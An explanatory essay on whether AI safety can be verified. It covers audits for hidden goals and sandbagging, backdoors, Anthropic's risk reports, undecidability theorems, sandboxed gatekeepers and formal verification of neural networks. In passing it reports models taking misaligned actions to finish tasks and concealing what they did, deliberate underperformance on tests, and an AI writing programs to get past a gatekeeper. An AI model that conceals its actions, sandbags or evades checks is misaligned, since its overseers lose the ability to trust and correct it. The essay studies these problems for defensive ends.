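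The more often an audit method detects hidden goals that exist, the more reassuring it is when the method finds no evidence of one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method detects half of all hidden goals, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 5%. If it detects nine in ten, the chance falls to about 1%. If it detects none, the chance stays at 10%, even if the audit took months.

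Researchers can estimate this detection rate with an auditing game, in which one team trains some models to have a hidden trait and another team tries to find out which models have it. In December 2025 AISI published such a game for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and used it to compare ten detection methods. A detection rate for planted traits may not apply to a goal that developed by itself during training, because such a goal could look quite different inside the network.

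Auditors also have to look for planted backdoors, which can defeat any feasible test. But Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the trigger rule entered training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with the weights and as many representative labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it.

Interpretability is therefore valuable even when it is unreliable, because it can raise the likelihood ratio above 1 where behavioural evidence leaves it at 1. But the draft case for the bank assistant needs a known chance of detecting an assistant that behaves well only in tests, and interpretability doesn't yet provide that. Until it does, the fourth row of that table remains unresolved, and a cautious bank would keep the daily limit.

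### When a published case needs correcting

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 as very low but not negligible. An internal team and METR both reviewed it with access to extra evidence. According to the report, both agreed with the level of risk but had doubts about some of the argument and evidence. This is a little uncomfortable because a safety case is meant to supply the reasons for its conclusion, though the reviewers may have had better reasons of their own.

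In April 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases concealed what they were doing. By August, the company had raised its broad estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

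The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another correction, which Anthropic made after discovering that its bioweapon filters had not covered the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The February report had not treated those platforms as a source of risk. Staff who read a selection of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It still changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

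Supporters of safety cases can fairly say this shows the method working, because the company had published a claim precise enough to correct. But outside reviewers would struggle to find this sort of gap, since they mostly examine the argument they receive. The people who approve a system may also understand that argument less well than its length suggests. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent without any person having understood them. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and list what they don't understand and whether it matters.

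## The view that no procedure can verify a general system

People who demand a proof and people who would accept a safety case disagree about how much evidence is enough, but both expect that some amount would suffice. Other researchers argue that mathematics rules this out for any system general enough to count as an AGI. In 2017 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced the word "unverifiability" for an informal version of this claim that covered proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, credits Yampolskiy and tries to turn the claim into theorems. If these theorems apply to real systems, a developer who builds safety into an AGI can never show that it worked, with or without formal methods.

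### A puzzle followed by a forbidden act

The argument starts with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can correctly tell, in every case, whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input.

Suppose such a program, $D$, exists. We can use it to write another program, $G$, which reads the text of any program and uses $D$ to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If $D$ outputs "stops", $G$ runs forever, and if $D$ outputs "runs forever", $G$ stops. When we run $G$ on its own text, $D$'s output about $G$ is therefore wrong, so $D$ cannot exist.

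Safety inherits this problem. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs, and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. The rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. Take any program $e$ and any input $w$, and write a new program $p_{e,w}$ that silently runs $e$ on $w$ and opens the safe if $e$ stops. Then

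$$p_{e,w} \text{ is safe} \iff e \text{ never stops on } w$$

A gatekeeper that correctly sorted every program into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) had already used this construction to show that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI will cause harm.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. The proof is almost the same. A program that does nothing either has the property or lacks it. Let $q$ be a program for which the opposite is true. Anyone who could tell whether the program "run $e$ on $w$, then behave like $q$" has the property could also tell whether $e$ stops on $w$. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether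 the code contains the word "transfer", which is easy to check.

The puzzle can also be an ordinary question in mathematics. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. The program is a few lines long and none of its code is hidden, and it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. It passed every test of up to a million steps, as expected, since mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to $4 \times 10^{18}$.

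Goldbach's conjecture is still open. Perelli and Pintz (2026), in *The exceptional set of Goldbach numbers within the set of squares*, cite a recent proof that the number of exceptions below $X$ grows no faster than roughly $X^{7/12}$, which is far from showing that there are none. *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (2026) claims to prove the conjecture, but number theorists have not accepted it.

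The Irish Times' *Goldbach's conjecture* explains that if the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle the conjecture, it must be true, because if it were false, a finite search would find an exception and disprove it. The program would then be safe, but nobody could prove that from those axioms.

### Watching catches violations but cannot clear every program

Pérez-Acle also considers a weaker requirement than having a gatekeeper decide. It uses a rulebook, which is a set of programs that each have a certificate. A certificate is a finite piece of evidence that a fixed checking program can examine in finite time, though finding it may take forever.

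For a program that opens the safe, the certificate can be the number of steps it takes. The checker runs the program for that many steps and sees whether the safe opens. So one rulebook can cover every unsafe program. But no rulebook can cover every safe program without also covering some unsafe ones. If one did, we could search both rulebooks at once for a certificate for $p_{e,w}$. We would eventually find one, and then we would know whether $e$ stops.

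Other kinds of rule are harder still to verify. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. Two runs that have matched so far may differ later, so no finite record can confirm compliance. If one run has published a line that the other hasn't, the other may just be slower, so a finite record may not confirm a violation either. The same is true of a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer.

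Observing the bank assistant can reveal a violation of the rule "never transfer money without approval", but can never prove that the assistant will always obey it. For "eventually pay every bill", observation can't even reveal a violation, because the assistant might still pay an unpaid bill tomorrow. If the rule sets a due date, an observer can detect a missed payment.

Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm every case of compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record settles each case for good. The paper therefore advises people to require a visible action from a program, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. This advice is useful for a single payment, but a finite record covers only finitely many inputs, so it cannot confirm that the program will show a signed approval before every future transfer.

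For a given sound rulebook, we can write a safe program that it fails to certify. The program, $q$, searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook contained such a certificate, $q$ would open the safe, and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore contains no such certificate, so $q$ searches forever and never opens the safe. Pérez-Acle built $q$ for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each $q$ was only about 940 characters longer than its checker. Adding $q$ to the rulebook by hand doesn't help much, because a new $q$ can be built the same way for the enlarged rulebook.

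Ordinary programs rarely cause this problem. Among 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but running it for 128 steps missed none at any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is only mildly comforting for AGI, since a system trying to get past a gatekeeper could write a program like $q$ on purpose.

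### Which theorem blocks which route

Gumbau Mezquita applies these ideas directly to AGI and argues that a verifier faces the same obstacle however it tries to get around it. The theorems rule out some very ambitious approaches, but each leaves much open.

| Route | What blocks it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Decide for every program whether it is safe on all inputs | Rice's theorem | Proofs about particular programs |
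| Prove every safe system safe within one formal system | Gödel's incompleteness theorem | Proofs for many safe systems, though not all |
| Certify every true safety claim about all finite machines | Trakhtenbrot's theorem | Proofs of particular claims, including ones that cover all finite machines |
| Check one finite machine completely | In the worst case, an infeasible amount of work | Small machines, and large ones with a helpful structure |
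| Predict for every system whether self-modification will change its safety | Rice's theorem again | Predictions for restricted kinds of change |

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic and has machine-checkable proofs leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. If the rulebook consists of everything that a sound formal system can prove safe, the statement that the program $q$ is safe is an example.

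Trakhtenbrot's theorem, from 1950, answers people who point out that real computers are finite. Suppose a verifier wants to certify claims about every possible finite machine, whatever its size. For any program $M$, we can write a logical sentence $\varphi_M$ that describes a complete run of $M$, laid out as a finite grid of moments and memory cells, with a last row in which $M$ stops. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when $M$ stops, so

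$$\neg\varphi_M \text{ holds in every finite structure} \iff M \text{ never stops}$$

A procedure that listed every sentence true of all finite structures would therefore list every program that never stops, and no procedure can do that. Each finite structure is easy to check in principle, but there are infinitely many of them. Particular claims about all of them can still have short proofs. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting routine works on lists of any length without trying each length.

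Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma from these results: no verifier for general systems can be sound, complete and fast all at once. When the goal is safety, completeness is by far the easiest of the three to give up.

### When the verified system changes itself

An AGI might rewrite its own code, so a proof about today's version may not apply to tomorrow's. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a function $\Phi$ that takes the code $x$ of one version and returns the code of the next. If $P$ is the set of safe behaviours and $\varphi_x$ is the behaviour of code $x$, the systems whose safety status stays the same are

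$$\{\,x : \varphi_x \in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P\,\}$$

Under certain conditions, no program can decide which systems keep their safety status when they change to a new version. The main conditions are that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's, and that at least one safe system becomes unsafe. The proof treats keeping safety status as a property of behaviour and applies Rice's theorem.

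Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. The paper's own example refutes this. In that example, a system counts as safe if it answers every input, and self-modification deletes every answer except the one for input 0, so every safe system becomes unsafe. If we know that the current version is safe, we can always correctly predict that the next one won't be. The only thing we can't decide in general is whether the current version is safe.

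A slightly different example does support the basic worry. Suppose a harmless program carries a file, which could contain any other program, and replaces itself with the contents of that file. A proof about the harmless program is then no evidence about its successor, and judging the successor is the original problem again. This proves that a certificate may not remain valid after the next self-modification, though it does not prove that no certificate ever can.

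The claim that a system must stop being general before anyone can certify its lasting safety depends on how "narrow" is defined. Gumbau Mezquita counts a system as narrow once its behaviour has stopped changing, meaning that every later version computes the same function. By this definition, a model with frozen weights would count as narrow even if it could do most of the intellectual work people do, though most people would call such a model an AGI.

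### Why testing and supervision don't fill the gap

The view is right only if informal methods fail too. Gumbau Mezquita considers any verifier that checks a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and passes the system if it behaves well on all of them. If version $t$ of a system behaves well on exactly the inputs that the verifier will try at stage $t$, and badly on all others, the verifier passes every version even though every version is unsafe.

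The construction requires knowing the test inputs in advance. A verifier that draws them at random after the system is built would catch these particular systems almost immediately. Even a system that misbehaves on 1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. Random testing still misses very rare failures, and a system that recognises tests can defeat it, as Santos-Grueiro's theorem about evaluation awareness implies, but those are separate arguments with their own assumptions.

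Gumbau Mezquita also writes that any verifier that finishes must look at a limited part of a system's behaviour. That is true of testers, who have to run the system, but someone who reads the code can cover infinitely many inputs with one short argument, as with the sorting routine. Proofs can therefore cover all the inputs that tests can't, although they can't cover all systems. Neither limit shows that both methods must fail for the same system, which is what would matter to a developer with one product to verify.

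A developer might instead ask a second AGI to check the first, and a third to check the second. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a weaker supervisor will miss problems, while one strong enough to understand an AGI is itself an AGI that somebody must verify, so the last supervisor is always unchecked. This is a serious objection to supervisors that must assess the system directly. It doesn't apply to a supervisor that only checks proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can verify a proof it could not have found.

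### What the Kolmogorov-complexity result adds

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a piece of data $x$ is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a million random digits have high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to produce them than to write them out.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses this measure to argue for a limit that no amount of computing could remove. Here $x$ records one interaction: the input, the AI's output and the policy that the output must obey. For any sound formal theory, the paper proves that when $n$ is large enough, the theory contains no proof of any statement of the form

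$$x \text{ complies with the policy} \;\wedge\; K(x) > n$$

Suppose there were such proofs for ever larger $n$. A short program could then search through all the theory's proofs, stop at the first of this form and print its $x$. This program needs only a fixed number of characters plus enough to write down $n$, so for large $n$ it is much shorter than $n$ characters. Its output contradicts the proof it found, whose conclusion is that no program that short can produce $x$.

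Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which only rules out proofs that an interaction both complies and is complex. The theorem holds mainly because the second part is unprovable for large $n$ whatever the policy, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. For example, under the policy "never send more than £500", a payment might include a reference made of a million random digits. The record is extremely complex, but a verifier only has to read the amount, so it can certify every compliant payment without proving that any of them is complex.

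The paper's contribution is therefore modest. It applies a known limit on proving complexity to records of AI behaviour, and argues that each output should come with its own proof. Pérez-Acle's program $q$ is better evidence that a rulebook of limited size must leave out some safe programs.

### One program instead of all programs

The impossibility theorems and a builder's task concern quite different things:

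$$\text{Theorem: no verifier } V \text{ is correct about every program } p$$

$$\text{Builder's task: find one useful program } p \text{ and a proof that } p \text{ is safe}$$

Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for verifying what every C program does, but particular C programs can still be verified. seL4, for example, is written in C and has machine-checked proofs. Its developers wrote it so that they could prove things about it, and they did not need a method that would also work on a program that searches for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture.

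Some of the 2026 literature overlooks this difference. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. A language that can express every computation does contain programs like that, but it also contains predictable ones, such as a program that adds two numbers and stops. Großmann (2026) is more careful in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, arguing that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, but also that such hardness results concern the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

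A program that no verifier can certify today may soon be certifiable. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture in September 2026, and the proof passed Lean. The proved statement is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A program that opens the safe if it finds an exception to this statement now has a certificate it lacked that summer. The Riemann hypothesis can also be written as a search for an exception, so its proof in November provided a certificate for another such program.

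The reply is weaker when the system is a trained network, because training determines the finished program and the builder doesn't choose it directly. A developer who looks for a proof only after training is closer to the position of the gatekeeper, who has to judge a program that somebody else wrote. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept this and conclude that alignment should come from the architecture. They propose starting with a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property and preserve it. Every system built from them then has the property too, and the number of such systems is unlimited.

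They also require that the AI always finish in a finite number of steps. For such a system $M$ they describe a filter. If $J(i,o)$ is a program that judges whether output $o$ is acceptable for input $i$, and $o^+$ is some output it accepts, then the filtered system returns

$$F(i) = \begin{cases} M(i) & \text{if } J(i, M(i)) = 1 \\ o^+ & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every output of $F$ satisfies $J$, whatever $M$ is. The payment gate works in much the same way, and its judgement includes the account holder's confirmation. Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty in practice is defining $J$, which they do not address.

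Gumbau Mezquita answers that finite machines don't escape the problem, because a complete check of one machine certifies only that machine. An AGI that modifies itself needs a guarantee for whichever machine it becomes next, which leads back to Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Checking even one machine may also be infeasible, since a machine with only 300 bits of memory has $2^{300}$ states, or about $10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle considers programs limited to $T$ steps and proves that a checker that is always right must spend roughly $T$ steps on some of them. In the worst case, it is therefore no faster than running the program in a sandbox and watching.

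This is a good answer to anyone who plans to check every state. It is less effective against the main proposal of Melo and colleagues, because a successor built from the same approved parts inherits the guarantee without a new search. A different problem with their plan is that many safety properties can be lost when parts are combined. An assistant that can only read a bank statement is harmless, as is one that can only post on a public page, but an assistant that does one and then the other can publish the statement. Finishing in finite time is a convenient but rather unrepresentative example, because a finite sequence of steps that each finish in finite time will also finish in finite time. Nobody has yet built anything like an AGI from parts with proofs.

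### What refusing costs

A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly if it may refuse whatever it can't certify. Pérez-Acle makes this precise. Let $P$ be the set of safe programs and $O$ the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to let through. It needs a set $A$ of admitted programs with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do its job exactly when some set $A$ of this kind has a membership test that always finishes. If the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, $O$ equals $P$ and the job is impossible for the rules described above. If the programs it must admit all share one simple, recognisable form, the job can be easy. Pérez-Acle points to eBPF, which runs small extensions inside an operating system's kernel. Its verifier admits only extensions it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

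How many safe systems go uncertified depends on the rule and on the quality of the verifier. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. Sound methods certified 98.2% of them for the rule about the safe, but only 42.6% of those with a known answer for the rule about secrets. Cruder tests reject more safe systems. In a separate study of tiny finite machines, a test that admitted only machines with no forbidden action anywhere in their description let through 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. These percentages count all programs or machines equally, though customers want only a few of them.

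Often the loss is smaller than the percentages suggest. If a program never tries to open the safe but nobody can prove it, the program can run in a sandbox that blocks any such attempt. The combination is easy to certify, and the program works as before, only a little more slowly. Even the Goldbach program could run this way. Because of undecidability, the gatekeeper can't know whether the block will ever be needed, but the customer doesn't need to know this.

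The sandbox works because it can detect the forbidden act when it happens. Leaked secrets are harder to detect, because whether a report leaks a secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different. Harm in general is harder still. If the assistant talks its owner into a ruinous investment, there may be no single step that a sandbox could detect and block. The obstacle here is the lack of a specification of harm, which would remain even if someone found a way around Rice's theorem.

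Refusing is also safe only when doing nothing is safe. A gatekeeper for a power grid can safely reject a new plan and keep yesterday's settings, but not if a storm has brought down half the lines. Gumbau Mezquita notes that an AGI that must prove each action safe will be unable to take some safe actions because the proofs are too complex. In an emergency, those could be the actions people most need, so the designers have to prove in advance that some fallback is acceptable or let a person handle the exceptions.

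### Changes that carry their own proof

The same approach works for self-modification. Suppose the system may propose any new version of itself, but a separate checker installs it only if it comes with a valid proof that it satisfies the specification. Otherwise the old version keeps running. If the first version satisfies the specification and the checker is sound, every later version will satisfy it too, without anyone having to predict which changes would be safe.

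Gumbau Mezquita discusses a version of this in which the system halts after each change until a verifier approves it, and objects that nothing guarantees in general that the check is correct. But a sound checker never accepts a false proof. The problem is that nobody can guarantee that a good change will have a proof anyone can find. The system would therefore improve more slowly than one without the restriction, and might get stuck. It would also have to wait for each check to finish, because a new version that starts work earlier is acting without a certificate. Developers in a race would be tempted to skip the wait.

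Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem about self-modification doesn't apply to a system that can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though such a system would be less able to improve. The payment gate's proof holds whatever the model proposes, so the model can even retrain itself completely, as long as none of the changes can reach the gate, the bank credentials or the program that confirms payments. A guarantee about the weights would need a new proof after every round of training.

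A change that replaces the checker with one based on stronger axioms can't come with a proof of this sort, because the old checker would have to accept a proof that the new one is sound. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency, so it cannot prove that a stronger system is sound either. The designers can forbid changes to the checker, or people can decide on other grounds whether to trust the new one.

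## What can be proved about a trained network today

Undecidability rules out a general procedure that can check every program, but a trained network with frozen weights is a single program, and in some ways a simple one. It multiplies, adds and applies simple nonlinear functions a fixed number of times, then stops. Programs called neural network verifiers can prove that such a network meets a specification for every input in a stated range. So far they do this for networks much smaller than a language model and for specifications much simpler than "cause no harm".

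### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$y = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

ReLU is a common bending function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The specification is that $y$ is always below 2.5. Tests can't establish this because there are infinitely many inputs.

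The method that takes the least computation tracks only the range of each quantity. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives $y \le 3$, which is true but too weak. The two terms can't reach their upper limits together, because the first needs $x_2 = 1$ and the second needs $x_2 = 0$, but tracking only the ranges loses this connection.

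Straight lines preserve some of it. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\operatorname{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$, so

$$y \;\le\; (x_1 + x_2) + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} \;=\; \tfrac{3}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; 2.5$$

This just misses. It proves that $y$ never exceeds 2.5, but not that it stays below.

The verifier can find the true maximum by splitting the problem into two cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and $y = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. If $x_1 < x_2$, the second ReLU outputs zero, and $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is below 2. So the true maximum is 2. The verifier has to add the formulas before bounding the result, because adding their separate upper bounds in the first case would give 3 again.

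The two methods that need little compute are sound, because the limit they give is never below the true maximum. They are incomplete, because they fail to certify a specification that the network meets. With enough splitting, a verifier can always decide whether a ReLU network meets such a specification, because once it has fixed which side of zero each unit is on, the network is a linear formula. If the specification had been $y < 1.9$, the search would have ended with a counterexample, such as $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

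Only one unit needed splitting here, since $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative. If $n$ units could fall on either side of zero, there could be $2^n$ cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as recounted in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Such a method probably doesn't exist, because it would also solve thousands of other hard problems. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This result is about the worst case, though. A good verifier splits the most important units first, and one split often settles which side of zero many other units fall on.

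### What the 2026 competition proved

Developers have entered their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting, as in the example above, but works on many cases at once on a graphics processor.

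Its results on six of the 24 benchmarks show how much the problems vary.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Turn advice meets a rule for a whole range of flight states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filter (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Everything in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
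| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | The label survives small changes of several sizes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photo classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | The label survives changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 | 0 | 0 |

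When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, checking a single property could take days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the problems unsolved for vision transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

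The overall 94% also overstates what the tools can do, since participants vote on which benchmarks count and tune their tools to them. The tools do worse on a newer benchmark, which uses networks trained to be easy to verify. Its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. In the competition, the tool settled 38 of 60 problems chosen to cover the whole range of difficulty. Training for verifiability also reduces accuracy. One of these networks correctly labels 57% of a standard set of small photos, and provably keeps the right label for only 35% when each pixel value may change by up to about 3% of its range. Ordinary networks correctly label over 90% of the same photos.

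The sentence filter comes closest to what a chatbot developer might want. One version recognises when a user asks whether the chatbot is a robot, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. A separate language model, which lies outside the proof, first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark checks whether the filter correctly labels every point in the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence's generated paraphrases. The filter failed in 61% of cases. Some failures may be harmless, because a box contains many points that no sentence produces. A proof about the box also does not cover paraphrases that fall outside it.

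### When a verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported result. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such results, largely because a last-minute bug garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark that its developers had designed to expose unsound verifiers by hiding counterexamples where the usual searches miss them. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, so the number of false proofs is lower, but Ladner and colleagues do not report it separately.

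Some "proved" verdicts aren't proofs. SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports success if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This benchmark can't show whether those proofs are correct, because its designers removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. ACT also had 10 wrong or unsupported results elsewhere in the competition.

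Most network verifiers report only a verdict, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the whole verifier. Checkable proofs, like those that Lean accepts, would solve much of this problem, which matters more now that AI writes verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the verifier Vibecheck with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months. It came second in the competition, settling 3,108 problems with no wrong results. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs that others can check.

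Rounding adds another assumption to the trusted base. Many verifiers model networks with exact arithmetic, but processors round after every step, so a network can behave slightly differently on two machines. The organisers now evaluate all counterexamples with the same software, but they accept that borderline cases have no answer that holds for every implementation.

### Bigger computers and better bounds for transformers

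Verifiers normally need the weights and the tables of bounds to fit in the memory of one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting them across two processors. One method divides both the weights and the calculation. It cut peak memory per processor from about 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but had to use plain ranges inside the divided parts. In a six-layer network, this moved the bounds by up to 792 units. The bounds were still sound, but far too loose to prove anything useful.

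The other method divides only the storage and reassembles each layer's weights when the calculation reaches that layer. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. During splitting, however, the settings that the verifier tunes for each unit took up more memory than the weights. Adding processors also can't keep up with the number of cases, which can double with every undecided unit.

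Transformers, the networks behind language models, add a difficulty of their own. A transformer's attention layers score how relevant each token is (a token is a word or part of one), and convert the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

Raising one token's score lowers all the other tokens' weights, so the verifier can't treat the tokens separately. It usually knows only a range for each score, and it needs the smallest possible value of $c_1a_1 + \dots + c_Ka_K$, where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove in *Vertex-Softmax* that this sum is smallest when every score is at one end of its range. If the tokens are sorted from smallest to largest $c_j$, those up to some cut-off have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. The verifier therefore needs to try only $K+1$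 cut-offs instead of $2^K$ combinations.

For small transformers that distinguish a handwritten 0 from a 1, this let the verifier certify 77.8% of correctly classified images, up from 20.3%, against changes of up to 3% of the brightness range. With all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1% to only 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can get a better limit from the ranges alone. A better limit requires information about how the scores change together, which is the kind of information that the ranges lost in the two-unit example.

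*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) approximates a one-layer transformer by a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads. Computer scientists have good algorithms for checking automata, but a proof about the automaton applies to the transformer only as far as the approximation is accurate. Building the automaton also requires a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of two, the table would have about $10^{20}$ entries.

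Llama 3.3, an open language model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest network in the competition and about a million times as many as the vision transformers. Its task is also much harder to verify. Going from two digits to ten eliminated nearly all the certificates, and a language model repeatedly chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, with each choice affecting the next.

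### Bounding the outputs of a language model

There is a way to prove something about a model of that size without analysing its weights layer by layer. For a fixed prompt, a language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product:

$$P(t_1 t_2 \dots t_n) = P(t_1)\,P(t_2 \mid t_1)\cdots P(t_n \mid t_1 \dots t_{n-1})$$

All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) explore this tree starting with the most probable branches, and run a checker on every complete answer they reach. The checker can be any program that always returns the same result for the same answer.

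Suppose answers with a total probability of 60% have passed the checker, 15% have failed, and 25% remain unexplored. The model's chance of giving an acceptable answer must be between 60% and 85%. Further exploring can only narrow this range, so the user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploring resolves all answers above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

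BEAVER was tested on five open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of an acceptable answer was below 90%. One task used Detoxify, a classifier that scores how toxic a text is, to check the answers. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 281 of 300 prompts as risky and one as safe, and left 18 undecided. Random sampling with the same computing budget certified only 52 as risky. Each prompt took about two minutes. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B did much better, with 54 risky prompts and 142 safe ones.

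A model could meet this standard of "safe" and still give a toxic answer one time in ten. BEAVER could rarely certify a failure rate of one in a million, because it saves time by leaving up to 1% of the probability unexplored at every token.

BEAVER also works only for short answers, and the answers in this task had at most 32 tokens. Suppose the model's most likely next token always has a probability of 90%. The most probable 32-token answer then has a probability of about 3%. After 66 tokens, even the most probable text falls below one in a thousand, the level at which BEAVER stopped exploring in this task. After 1,000 tokens, its probability is about $10^{-46}$, so there is no small set of likely answers to check.

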